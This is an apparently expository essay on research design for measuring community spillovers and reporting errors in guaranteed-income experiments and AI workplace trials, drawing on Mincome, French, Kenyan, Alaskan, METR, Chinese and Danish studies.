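| Group | Households | Two years before | Three years during | Change |
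| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dauphin | 147 | 75.3% | 60.6% | −14.7 points |
| Scattered families on the same plan | 45 | 78.0% | 66.4% | −11.6 points |
| Control group | 100 | 79.0% | 75.7% | −3.4 points |

Labour market participation fell by 11.3 percentage points more in Dauphin than in the control group, which Calnitsky and Latner take as the effect of Mincome. It fell by 3.1 points more in Dauphin than among the scattered families. Calnitsky and Latner attribute this difference, nearly 30 percent of the total effect, to living among neighbours with the same offer.

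Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It relies on the assumption that participation would have changed by the same amount in all three groups without the payments. That is doubtful here, because 39 percent of the Dauphin sample was over 50, compared with 13 percent of the control group, and older people were more likely to retire. But retirement cannot explain the whole estimated fall in participation, since the estimated fall among young households was even larger, at 18.6 percentage points.

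The community part is much less certain than the overall effect. Its published standard error is 2.1 points, so a difference of 3.1 points could plausibly be due to chance. The true standard error is probably far larger, because the published ones match what a researcher would get by treating every month of every household as a separate observation, and a household without wages in March will usually have none in April either. If changes in participation varied between households with a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error would be about 5 points for the overall effect and 7 for the community part. The overall effect would still be hard to attribute to chance, but the community part could easily be zero or several times as large as the estimate.

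The 11.3-point fall in labor market participation was among the 147 households, not across the town. These households had all chosen to join and had stayed to the end, and people who were planning to stop work had the most to gain from joining. If a fifth of the town responded as these households did and nobody else changed, participation across Dauphin would have fallen by only about 2 points.

Census figures partly support a temporary effect among men. After adjusting for age, Calnitsky and Latner found a clear gap in male participation between Dauphin and the rest of rural Manitoba in 1976, but little gap in 1971 or 1981. They found no such pattern among women.

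In August 1976, 407 participants answered a survey about life on the programme. Some 98 percent said that being on Mincome had never caused them problems with people or businesses in the town, and 93 percent said they had never felt embarrassed about it. Of 322 people who gave a reason for joining, 11 mentioned the influence of friends, relatives or neighbours. Joining evidently carried little stigma, but the survey did not cover whether people worked less because their neighbours did.

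### Hospital and school records in Dauphin

Ethics rules prevented Forget from identifying the recipients in the health records, so she studied everyone who had lived in Dauphin continuously from 1974 to 1978, whether or not they had received money. She matched each person with three others from southern and central rural Manitoba. The matches had similar families and, in 99 percent of cases, the same sex and year of birth.

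Before Mincome, Dauphin residents were hospitalized 8.5 percent more often than the people they were matched with, but the gap had closed by the end of the 1970s. Evelyn Forget therefore reported that Mincome had cut hospital stays by 8.5 percent, particularly for accidents, injuries and mental illness. Visits to doctors for mental health problems also fell. She found no improvement in birthweight and no rise in births or family break-ups.

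While the payments lasted, grade 11 students in Dauphin were also more likely to go on to grade 12, the final year, than students in Winnipeg or elsewhere in rural Manitoba. Before and after the payments, they were less likely to do so than students in Winnipeg. These are enrolment figures for one small town, with no adjustment for changes in the population.

The fall in hospital stays is surprisingly large, because if only the third of families who qualified had changed, their hospital use would have had to drop by about a quarter. Forget suggests two reasons why other families might have benefited. Farming incomes were unpredictable, so a guarantee reduced worry even in families that never claimed. People also influence each other; for example, a student may stay in school because friends are staying.

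Green (2021), in *A Reanalysis of ‘The Town with No Poverty’*, used Forget's hospital figures and came to the opposite conclusion. He subtracted the comparison group's rate from Dauphin's for each year from 1970 to 1985. The gap was already shrinking before the payments began, and it kept shrinking for years after they ended. Two of the largest falls came in the first year after the experiment and between 1981 and 1982. Forget had counted every year from 1974 to 1985 as part of the treatment in her statistical model.

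In simplified form, Green's preferred model is

gap = a + bt + cM + e

Here t is the year, b is the long-run trend in the gap, M is 1 in the Mincome years and 0 otherwise, and c is the effect of Mincome. Leaving out bt, as Forget had done, makes a steady trend look like an effect of the payments. Green estimates the trend as a fall of about 1.8 percent a year. Between 1972, the middle of the years before Mincome, and 1979, that adds up to about 12 percent, which is more than the 8.5 percent fall.

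With the trend included, hospital use in Dauphin was about 5 percent *higher* during Mincome than it would otherwise have been. Green suggests that people with a secure income could afford to take time off for treatment. If so, hospital use would be a poor measure of health, because a rise could mean people were getting care they had put off.

In a reply also titled *A Reanalysis of "The Town with No Poverty"*, Forget (2022) stands by her original conclusion. She argues that Green relies heavily on data from 1974 and 1975, when people in Dauphin already knew that Mincome was coming, and that he makes questionable assumptions about how rural hospitals work.

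The announcement might well have changed behaviour in 1974, but it does not readily explain why the gap kept shrinking in the 1980s, unless the benefits of three years of payments were still growing long after the payments ended. Green also reports that his conclusions held when he dropped the years before 1972 or after 1979. His 5 percent rise is also uncertain, because it assumes that the trend was a straight line, and there are only five years of data from before the payments. The published version, Green's *A Reanalysis of "The Town with No Poverty"* (2022), is more cautious than the working paper. It questions whether the data are useful at all for this purpose, and says that they show a rise "if anything". The hospital records do not support the claim that a guaranteed income would partly pay for itself through lower health costs.

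### What one treated town can establish

Forget had records on thousands of people, but they all used the same hospital and depended on the same harvests. If a popular doctor retired or the price of canola fell, everyone in Dauphin was affected at once. Matching each resident with three people elsewhere cannot remove that problem, and adding more matches would not help.

One way to allow for it is to compare towns instead of people. Suppose officials choose one town at random from 20 and find that its hospital use fell further than in any of the other 19. If the programme had no effect, the chosen town would still show the largest fall by chance one time in 20. Even this most extreme result only just meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and with fewer than 19 comparison towns no result could meet it. The calculation also assumes a random choice, whereas officials chose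 Dauphin because they thought it typical of the province in income, family size and population growth.

Researchers can still learn some things from a trial in one town. The Dauphin trial showed that a small office could run a guaranteed income mostly by post, that poor people would sign up, and that the local labour market would not collapse. Failures that large would have been obvious without statistics, but an effect of 5 or 10 percent would be much harder to detect.

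Three years may also be too short for new norms to form. A person who would have felt ashamed to leave work in 1974 might have felt the same in 1977, even if half the people on their street were receiving payments. The community effect in Dauphin could therefore have grown if the programme had continued.

### Job placement in 235 French labour markets

Researchers can avoid relying on a single town by running a trial in many towns and varying the share of people treated in each. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, did this in France with a programme that helped unemployed graduates under 30 find work. Private agencies gave each participant a dedicated adviser, who met them weekly and looked for suitable vacancies. An agency received its full fee only if the person found a job of at least six months and was still in work six months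 later.

The trial used two-stage randomisation:

1. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar places. Within each group, they randomly assigned one place to each of five treated shares: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent.
2. In each place, they randomly chose that share of the eligible job seekers and offered them the programme. About a third accepted.

Crépon and colleagues had too few participants to measure precisely how the results changed with each step from 0 to 100 percent. Graduates made up only 19 percent of young job seekers on average, so raising the treated share of graduates from 25 to 75 percent raised it by only 9.5 points among all young people looking for work. They therefore also used a simpler model:

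Y = α + βZP + δP + γX + e

P is 1 in any place where someone got the offer, Z is 1 for a person who got it, and X covers other characteristics. The direct effect is β and the spillover is δ. People who got the offer gained β + δ compared with people in places where no one did. The table gives the results in percentage points after eight months for those who were not working at the start.

| Outcome | Direct effect | Spillover on people without the offer | Gain to people with the offer |
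| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-term job of more than six months | +2.3 | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Any long-term job | +2.5 | −2.1 | +0.4 |

A trial without the untreated places would have produced only the figures in the first column. Most of the apparent gain in long-term jobs came from the effect in the second column, because graduates who did not get the offer did worse than they would have without the programme. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the share of graduates with long-term jobs fell by almost a percentage point in places where half of them got the offer. But the real change could well have been zero. The spillover on long-term jobs is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and neither the spillover on fixed-term jobs nor the gain to people who got the offer is significant.

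Other results fit the idea that participants got jobs that other job seekers would otherwise have taken. The losses were largest where unemployment was high, as one would expect if extra effort to find work does not make employers hire more people. For fixed-term jobs, the losses were about three times as large in occupations where graduates mostly compete with each other. But the losses appeared among men and not among women, which Crépon and colleagues had not expected and could not fully explain. When researchers compare many subgroups, some differences will arise by chance.

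The direct effect had disappeared within a year, as graduates without the offer found work too. Job seekers without degrees may also have lost out, but the researchers had no data on them. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had created a negligible number of jobs for its cost.

### Cash in 653 Kenyan villages

Spillovers can also help people outside the treatment group. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The payments came from GiveDirectly, a charity co-founded by Paul Niehaus, one of the researchers.

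The researchers grouped neighbouring villages and randomly assigned each group to high or low saturation. They then randomly chose two-thirds of the villages in each high-saturation group for treatment, and one-third in each low-saturation group. In a treated village, every household with a thatched roof, about a third of all households, received the money. The payments amounted to more than 15 percent of a year's output in the treated villages.

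Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 percent more than they would have otherwise, and recipients' spending had risen by roughly the same amount. Recipients had bought more from local businesses, which paid out more in wages and profits to recipients' neighbours. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar from GiveDirectly raised local income by about $2.50 in total.

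A simple comparison of recipients with non-recipients would have found almost no difference in spending at that point, and a researcher might have concluded that the money had achieved nothing. In the notation above, the direct effect was close to zero, but the spillover was about 13 percent. In the French trial, by contrast, the control group's losses made the programme look better than it was.

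Treating whole villages would not have confined the effects to the treatment group, since the average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages. Business revenue depended mainly on how much money had arrived in the surrounding area, much less on whether the business's own village had received any. A trial that compared treated villages with their untreated neighbours would have missed much of the benefit.

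Average prices rose by only 0.1 percent, and by less than 1 percent even when payments peaked, although economists had worried that so much cash would cause inflation. Egger and colleagues suggest that prices rose so little because local businesses had plenty of spare capacity. The average non-farm business had fewer than two customers an hour, so a shopkeeper or mill owner could serve more people without hiring anyone. Businesses in a busy city might have less spare capacity.

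The money also came from outside the area. A government that raised taxes to pay for the same transfers would reduce spending in some places while increasing it in others, so the national gain could be much smaller than the local one.

### Alaska's permanent dividend

Alaska comes closer to a lasting universal programme, because it has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states that resembles Alaska before the dividend began. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after the dividend began.

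Jones and Marinescu found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. These estimates combine the payments' effects across Alaska, including people who worked less because they had more money and people who found work because others were spending more. Jones and Marinescu think these two effects roughly cancelled out. As evidence, they found that employment did better in industries that sell to local people than in those that sell outside the state.

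Because the dividend is permanent, Alaskans have no reason to take time off before it ends. But it is a weak test of a negative income tax. The dividend is too small to live on, and it does not shrink as people earn more, so it has no substitution effect. Alaska is also just one state, with an unusual, oil-dependent economy. A mixture of other states can match its past employment without being hit by the same shocks later.

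### AI across a whole labour market

No published trial appears to have given an AI tool to randomly chosen towns or local labour markets and withheld it from others. Larger trials that randomise people or tasks would not be a substitute. Researchers at an online jobs site could test an application tool on half a million people and estimate the difference between users and non-users very precisely, but they still would not know whether anyone had found a job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

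AI could also change how employers read applications. Suppose each of the 1,000 job seekers in the invented town normally applies for ten jobs, so that each vacancy attracts 20 applications. If AI lets everyone apply for 40 jobs, each vacancy attracts 80. Employers may then read each application less carefully, or rely more on personal contacts. A well-written cover letter could also stop being a sign of a careful applicant once AI helps everyone write one. In a small trial, employers still trust good letters, and the AI users benefit from that trust.

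Similar problems could arise if AI writes job adverts. When an advert takes a minute to write, an employer may post one without being sure they want to hire. A trial that counted adverts would show an increase, though applicants might be wasting time on jobs that employers never fill. Researchers should count hires in the whole market, including those made by employers without the tool.

Inside firms, spillovers can make AI look better or worse than it is. If colleagues in the control group copy an AI user's methods, the measured benefit will shrink. But Chen and Stratton found that AI-written code took colleagues longer to review. If those colleagues are in the control group, the extra reviewing will slow their own work and widen the gap between the groups, so a delay caused by AI will be measured as a benefit.

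Students also compete for a fixed number of university places. An AI tutor that raises exam marks will help a few students get into a popular university, but it cannot do so for every student in the country. It may still teach them all more mathematics, so a trial should measure learning as well as admissions.

### Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

Without community trials, economists have to look for wider effects in ordinary employment records. One approach is to compare young workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming, with those in occupations where it can do few. Displacement can distort these comparisons too.

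Suppose 1,000 young people work in occupations exposed to AI and 1,000 work in other occupations. AI eliminates 100 of the exposed jobs, and all 100 people find work in the other occupations. Employment has fallen by 10 percent in the first group and risen by 10 percent in the second, so a researcher comparing them will report a relative fall of 20 percentage points. Yet the same number of young people have jobs. The comparison also doesn't measure whether their new jobs are worse.

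The comparison can also understate the harm. If the 100 programmers push 100 other people out of work in shops and cafés, total employment falls by 100, but employment in the unexposed occupations does not change. If AI leads firms to hire fewer people of every kind, the fall will be the same in both groups and will not show up in the comparison.

Another difficulty is that software companies may cut recruitment for reasons other than AI, such as higher interest rates or having hired too many people a few years earlier. Comparing young workers with older ones in the same occupation removes the effect of slumps that hit both equally. But employers who want to save money often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, so a slump will usually hurt new entrants most, even without AI.

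Green's reanalysis suggests that researchers should plot the gap in young people's employment between occupations exposed to AI and those that aren't, for as many years as possible before ChatGPT appeared. If employment was already falling behind in the exposed occupations, AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A flat line followed by a sharp fall would be stronger evidence that AI had an effect, though it would not rule out a change in interest rates at about the same time as the cause.

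### Choosing a design for AI

Two-stage randomisation gives the clearest answer because it measures the direct effect and the spillover in the same trial. Researchers might give the application tool to nobody in some towns, half the job seekers in others and everyone in the rest. The main drawback is that this design needs many places. People in the same town share the same shocks, so 1,000 of them provide much less information than 1,000 people from all over the country.

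The places must also be separate markets. This was a reasonable assumption in the French trial, because only 17 percent of eligible young people who found work had to move for it. It would also be reasonable for an AI tool used by shop assistants. But freelance translators compete with people in other countries, so a trial that randomised by town would miss most of the effect on them. An online marketplace could instead randomise by language pair, giving the tool to all translators from Polish to English and to none from Czech to English, although some translators will work in both pairs.

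If a government or company intends to give everyone the tool eventually, it can introduce it region by region in random order. This is easier to defend politically, as nobody misses out for good. Researchers compare the regions that have the tool with those still waiting. This has the same two problems as delayed access for individuals. The comparison ends when the last region gets the tool, and people who are waiting may change their plans, much as Forget thinks people in Dauphin did after the announcement. For example, a firm that expects AI next year may decide not to take on an apprentice this year. Its region would then have fewer apprentices even before the tool arrived, so the comparison would understate the tool's harm to apprentices.

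The order has to be random, because officials will be tempted to start with the regions that are keenest or have the best internet connections, and those may already be growing faster.

The cheapest option is to run an ordinary trial and use an economic model to predict what would happen if everyone were treated. A model can work well for wages. Suppose a guaranteed income would make everyone want to work 7 percent fewer hours at current wages. If a 1 percent rise in wages leads people to work 0.3 percent more and employers to demand 0.5 percent fewer hours, then

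rise in wages = 7/(0.3 + 0.5) = 8.75 percent

fall in hours = 0.5 × 8.75 = 4.4 percent

Higher wages would bring back more than a third of the lost hours. This estimate depends on the figures 0.3 and 0.5, which must come from other sources, and on how much demand changes when families spend their payments.

For displacement, the choice of model matters even more. In the invented trial, 60 percent of users and 40 percent of the others found work. If the number of jobs is fixed, giving everyone the tool would not change employment. But if employers create a new job for every extra person the tool makes employable, the control group lost nothing, so 40 percent is the rate without the tool, and giving it to everyone would raise employment by 20 percentage points. The trial results fit both models, but a few towns without the tool would show which is right, because 50 percent of job seekers there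 would find work under the first model and 40 percent under the second.

Researchers could therefore test a model against results from a few treated and untreated towns. They would estimate the model from a large trial of individuals, then publish its predictions for the towns before collecting the towns' results. Half a dozen towns would be too few to measure an effect precisely, but they might be enough to reject a model that was wrong by 10 or 20 points.

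## Surveys checked against records

A trial with comparable groups, little dropout and enough towns can still give a wrong answer if people report their lives inaccurately. The income experimenters relied mainly on asking people how much they worked. When researchers later compared some of the answers with wage records that employers had filed with state governments, several results shrank or disappeared.

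### Why treated families had a reason to hide work

With a reduction rate of 50 percent, a family that earned $200 and reported none of it received $100 more than it was owed. A family that hid a job from the payments office also had good reason to hide it from the experiment's interviewers. A control family received no payment, so it gained nothing by hiding a job. Burtless identifies this difference in motive as a source of bias.

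The bias depends on how the errors in the two groups compare:

measured effect = true effect + (average error in treatment group − average error in control group)

Suppose every family earns $500 a month and the payments have no effect on work. If every family forgets to mention $50 from odd jobs, both groups report $450 and the comparison is still correct. If only the families receiving payments leave out the $50, the payments seem to have reduced earnings by 10 percent. Neither a larger sample nor random assignment would fix this error, because being assigned to the payments gives a family the motive to hide its earnings.

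Employers reported their workers' wages to state unemployment insurance offices and had no stake in a family's payment, so these records could be used to check the earnings that families reported. In 1981, David Greenberg, Robert Moffitt and John Friedmann used such records for Gary. Greenberg and Halsey (1983), in *Systematic Misreporting and Effects of Income Maintenance Experiments on Work Effort*, did the same for Seattle-Denver. The table shows Burtless's figures for reported earnings beside his summary of the checks.

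| Group | Reported change in yearly earnings (1985 dollars) | After the check against wage files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gary, husbands | −$830 (−5.0%) | No fall in earnings |
| Gary, single mothers | −$280 (−13.9%) | No fall in earnings |
| Seattle-Denver, husbands | −$1,070 (−6.4%) | Probably only slightly smaller |
| Seattle-Denver, wives | −$710 (−17.6%) | Almost no fall |
| Seattle-Denver, single mothers | −$1,000 (−14.9%) | Probably only slightly smaller |

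Much of the apparent fall in employment also disappeared in Gary. Burtless describes the Seattle-Denver correction as less reliable than the one for Gary.

The result for Seattle-Denver wives matters most, because that trial accounts for about $400 of the $480 average fall in wives' earnings that Burtless calculated across the four American experiments. He also estimated that Seattle-Denver spent three dollars to make a poor couple one dollar better off, because the couple received $2,700 in payments but lost almost $1,800 in earnings, about $700 of it the wife's. If the wife hid that $700 instead of losing it, the couple was about $1,600 better off, and each dollar of gain cost $1.70. Burtless points out that taxpayers pay the same either way, because the payment depends on what the family reports.

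Riddell and Riddell's estimates of large reductions in wives' working hours in New Jersey and Denver also come from interviews. Restoring the missing families made the sample more representative but could not correct any misreporting in those interviews.

### What the wage files leave out

Wage records are also incomplete. *Bounding the Effects of Social Experiments* (Grogger 2013) reports that unemployment insurance wage records cover about 90 percent of American jobs but miss 10 to 20 percent of employment among people on welfare. Cash jobs such as cleaning or babysitting often go unrecorded.

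When the two sources disagree, the survey may be right, because wage records miss cash work. A wife who used her family's payments to give up a cash cleaning job would truthfully report lower earnings, while her wage record would show no change. The group averages could look the same if she had instead kept a factory job and hidden it. Researchers can tell these cases apart by comparing the two sources person by person, because a factory employer will have reported wages for months in which the wife claimed to have none.

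Wage files of this kind also record earnings, not hours, so researchers cannot use them to check the 7 and 17 percent figures directly. The Gary check could not correct for the imbalance between that city's groups, which may have hidden part of a real fall in work.

People who move to another state also distort the results, because their earnings in the old state's file drop to zero even if they have found a better job. If 10 percent of the treatment group and 5 percent of the control group move away to take jobs, and the payments have no other effect, employment in the treatment group will appear to fall by 5 percentage points relative to the control group.

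Grogger examined this problem in a Connecticut welfare experiment with 4,803 participants. According to the state's files, the new rules raised employment by 4 to 7 percentage points in every quarter. But 17 percent of participants had no recorded earnings after they entered the trial, and nobody knew how many of them had left Connecticut. If that share was the same in both groups, the worst-case bounds on the employment effect would be 34 percentage points apart. Grogger narrowed the bounds with welfare and food stamp files, since people still collecting benefits in Connecticut had not moved away, but he still found the programme's effects ambiguous.

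A single company's payroll has the same gap in a worse form, because anyone who leaves the company disappears from it, whether they found a better job or became unemployed. Researchers who want to know how an AI tool affects careers need a national or state file that follows people from one employer to the next.

### Developers who believed they were faster

Unlike the families in Gary, who knew what they had earned, workers who use AI may not know how much time it saves them, because they rarely do the same job both with and without it.

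METR's first trial showed how far wrong they can be. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The trial had four steps:

1. The developers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
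2. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developers did the work, usually while recording their screens, and logged the time they spent before and after a colleague reviewed it.
4. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They could also work without AI if they thought it would not help.

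| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that took 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they needed 80 minutes with it, when they really needed about 119.

The developers also reported the measured times themselves, but they had just observed what they were reporting. They did not have to guess how long the task would have taken under the other condition, because the researchers made that comparison. If the developers' faith in AI had influenced their logs, it would probably have made AI look faster. Becker and colleagues also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, 29 percent of the total working time, to see what the developers did.

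The researchers considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five had contributed and evidence against six, and reached no clear conclusion on the other ten. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, and the projects had strict standards that an AI model might lack information about.

The 19 percent figure applies to a few experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew very well. Models have improved a great deal since then, and even the distorted data from METR's next trial suggested a time saving. The earlier result still matters because experienced professionals who had logged their time on every task were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower. Nobody can tell from 16 people how large such errors are today, or whether users of current tools overestimate or underestimate the benefit. A trial should therefore measure the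 time each group takes, and treat workers' estimates of the time saved as evidence of what they believe.

### When using AI becomes a target

Computer logs don't depend on people's memory, but people can change what the logs contain. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 15 percent tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a warning the first time and a fine of about 2 percent of average monthly pay after that.

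By the end of June, 59 percent of employees had used the assistant. But many of them were plainly working to the target:

- In 12 percent of cases, an employee who used the assistant in a given month sent exactly 200 queries, and in 95 percent of cases the total was no more than 220.
- On each working day in the first half of the month, employees sent about 3 percent of the month's queries. In the last few days, the figure was 7 to 8 percent.
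- Of all queries, 31 percent either repeated an earlier query word for word or had nothing to do with work.

An AI model rated the queries by relevance to work, and its ratings matched human judges' ratings well on a sample of 1,000. The 31 percent may be too low, because an employee could also meet the target by asking new, work-related questions whose answers nobody needed.

In July the company cut the target to 100 but left its branches to tell their staff. Nineteen branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 still enforced the old target in December. Gong and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate the effect of the cut. Employees sent 29 fewer queries a month, a fall of 30 percent. About 26 of the 29 were repeated or off-task queries, and the fall in other queries was small enough to be due to chance. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 percent.

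The evidence on queries is stronger than the evidence on sales. The sales figures cover just over 500 people in eight branches, and their margin of error runs from about 1 to 14 percent. Local managers decided when each branch switched, so the timing was not random. Sales at the branches had moved together before the change, but a branch that passes on a head office memo promptly may also be better run in other ways. The time saved also seems too small to explain the result. Even if each query took five minutes, 29 fewer queries would save less than two and a half hours a month, or under 2 percent of a full-time job. The lower target may have helped mainly by easing the rush at the end of the month, or by leading salespeople to use the assistant for more useful tasks.

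The employees invented activity for much the same reason that families in Gary hid it, because money depended on the number being recorded. A researcher who counted every logged query as real would also underestimate how much time a real one saves. Suppose the assistant saves an employee two hours a month and the log shows 200 queries for that month. That is 36 seconds per query, but if 62 of the queries were filler, the other 138 saved about 52 seconds each. An employer in a trial should therefore not set targets for, or pay bonuses on, any figure that the researchers plan to use.

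Pressure from management does not always produce fake activity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company with a "2x" mandate for its developers. The number of pull requests (code changes submitted for colleagues to review) rose by about 77 percent. Developers trying to inflate the count could have split their work into smaller requests, but the median request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The rise in the count also began when each developer started using AI, and it jumped only slightly at the date of the mandate. The study does not measure how much the extra code was worth. Longer requests are weak evidence of value because, as Becker and colleagues note, AI can write wordier code that does the same thing.

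### Which outcome to count

An accurate record can still measure the wrong stage of the work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that followed software from the first line of code to the user. Developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180 percent, but they started only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software than developers without AI. More apps reached the app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

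At the peak, coding activity was 2.8 times its earlier level and releases were 1.3 times theirs, so each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. A trial that counted code would have reported an increase six times as large as a trial that counted releases (180% versus 30%). The researchers attribute the gap to the later stages of the work, which still depend on people. Downloads face a different limit because users have limited time for new apps.

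The outcomes differed in another way in Alibaba's customer service trial. Ni and colleagues compared customers' ratings of the service with whether they came back about the same problem within three days.

| Outcome | Before the trial | Effect of access to the AI assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.042 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points |
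| Length of chat | About 8 minutes | −1.1% |
| Customer returned within three days | 38% | No detectable effect |

Customers were slightly happier with the conversation, but their problems were no more likely to be solved. Agents with the assistant replied faster and did more of the talking, and their customers wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures. This may help customers even if a refund takes just as long. Ni and colleagues argue that a company looking only at repeat contacts would miss this benefit.

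Neither measure is complete. Customers rated only about 15 percent of chats, and although that share was similar in both groups, different kinds of customers may have responded in each. Repeat contacts are harder to misreport than ratings, but counting them misses dissatisfied customers who give up.

Among the fifth of agents with the highest ratings before the trial, those with access to the assistant received lower ratings and had more customers come back. They also spent longer away from each conversation while handling others, so the assistant may have disrupted a routine that already worked. Because the survey and the records both showed worse results, a quirk in either one is unlikely to explain the decline.

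### Time savings that never reach the payroll

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers across Denmark in late 2024, covering 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect, including accounting, teaching and software development. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces replied. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation.

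Many workers reported benefits. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained staff to use them, 93 percent of workers had used one for work and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT appeared, users' earnings and recorded hours had changed no differently from those of similar non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. They also found no effect among daily users or people who reported large gains.

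The Danish payroll records can't show whether the reported time savings were imaginary, as those in METR's trial were. An employee who saves an hour a day and spends it on other work has the same recorded hours as before, and the same salary until someone agrees to raise it. Some 85 percent of users said they had put the saved time into other tasks. In Gary, the survey and the wage files both measured earnings, so one could be used to correct the other. The Danish survey measured time saved, while the payroll measured paid time, so both could be accurate.

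The Danish study is strong evidence that chatbots had not yet changed average pay or hours among early users. It was not randomised, so people who chose to use chatbots may have been heading for different careers anyway. Its records end in December 2024, before AI agents became common at work.

Other results suggest that averages hide some early changes. Users were more likely to have changed occupation since chatbots arrived, often into IT support or office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed workers, although people often change jobs because they are offered more money. Humlum warns in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, RFBerlin's summary of the paper, that anyone who looks only at headline employment and wage figures will miss such changes.

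Some changes appeared only in the survey, since payroll files do not record workers' tasks. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools said they had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere.

### Happiness and housework in Winnipeg

For well-being, autonomy and trust, a person's own answer is usually the best evidence available. The income experimenters collected few such answers, except in Mincome. Its staff gave couples in Winnipeg a questionnaire about their marriage and housework before random assignment, and repeated it roughly two years later. They also asked about general happiness three times during the payment period. The answers stayed on paper until Riddell and Riddell recovered them.

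| | Women: control group | Women: effect of the offer | Men: control group | Men: effect of the offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happy in general | 84.7% | +4.6 points | 80.0% | +5.2 points |
| Agree with partner about housework | 44.3% | +12.1 points | 51.4% | +4.1 points |
| Satisfied with partner's help at home | 57.4% | +15.5 points | 83.4% | +6.7 points |
| Happy with the marriage | 75.4% | +12.4 points | 85.3% | +6.6 points |

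All four results for women are statistically significant. For men, the effect on general happiness is also significant, but the effects on satisfaction with their marriage and their partner's help are significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and the effect on agreement about housework is not significant even at that level. Riddell and Riddell report that satisfaction with a husband's help and agreement about housework each rose by 27 percent among women, in relative terms. For example, about 73 percent of women in the treatment group were satisfied with their husband's help, compared with 57 percent in the control group.

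On the earlier questionnaire, before the payments, the two groups gave similar answers, with 86.6 percent of women in the control group and about 89 percent in the treatment group happy with their marriage. Two years later, the figure had fallen to 75.4 percent in the control group but was still about 88 percent in the treatment group. The payments seem to have prevented a decline in marital happiness rather than increased it.

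The control group's decline might reflect the ordinary strain of living on little money, which the payments relieved. It might also reflect disappointment at being left out, which a programme that covered everyone would not cause. Dropout might also explain it, since the number of women answering the marriage question fell from 691 to 496. Riddell and Riddell found no significant difference at enrolment between the answers of women who later left and those who stayed, but they tested the payment and control groups together.

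Some treated couples may also have given cheerful answers because they were grateful for the money. Gratitude alone doesn't explain the pattern well, because it should have affected men and women alike, but agreement about housework rose three times as much among women. Women in the treatment group also reported going to church about a fifth more often than those in the control group, while men reported no change. Still, the interviewers worked for the project that paid the families, and the data cannot rule out that some couples answered to please them.

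The survey answers predicted what couples did later, which is one reason to take them seriously. Couples who were happy with their marriage at enrolment were about 7 percentage points less likely to split up during the experiment. The payments had no detectable effect on separations in Winnipeg, but this does not contradict the survey. If 12 percent more marriages are happy, and each happy marriage is 7 percentage points less likely to break up, separations should fall by less than one percentage point, which is too small a change for the experiment to have detected.

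### Getting trustworthy answers in an AI trial

Workers in an AI trial have several reasons to misreport their experience. An employee who wants to keep a paid licence may exaggerate its benefits. One who fears that the company will cut jobs may understate them, and one who thinks the boss will read the answers may say what the boss wants to hear. Researchers therefore cannot assume, as they could in Gary, that they know the direction of the bias.

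Researchers running AI trials should ask participants the main questions before anyone knows which group they will be in, as Mincome did. This baseline allows the usual checks on balance and dropout, and shows whether an effect came from a rise in one group or a fall in the other. It also makes the estimate more precise. If answers before and during the trial have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier answers removes 36 percent of the variance, which improves precision as much as enlarging the sample by more than half.

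The treatment and control groups should answer identical questions in the same weeks. Researchers could ask everyone "How often did you decide the order of your own tasks last week?" rather than "Has AI given you more control over your work?", which a control group without AI cannot answer and which suggests the desired answer. They can add questions about the tool for the treatment group, but these should come after the shared questions.

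The employer and the company selling the AI tool should not collect the answers or see them individually. A university or survey firm can hold the data and give the employer only averages for large groups. Participants need to know this before they answer, and they need to know that their answers will not affect their access to the tool. Employees may still have reasons to misreport, such as the hope that a good average will persuade their employer to renew the contract.

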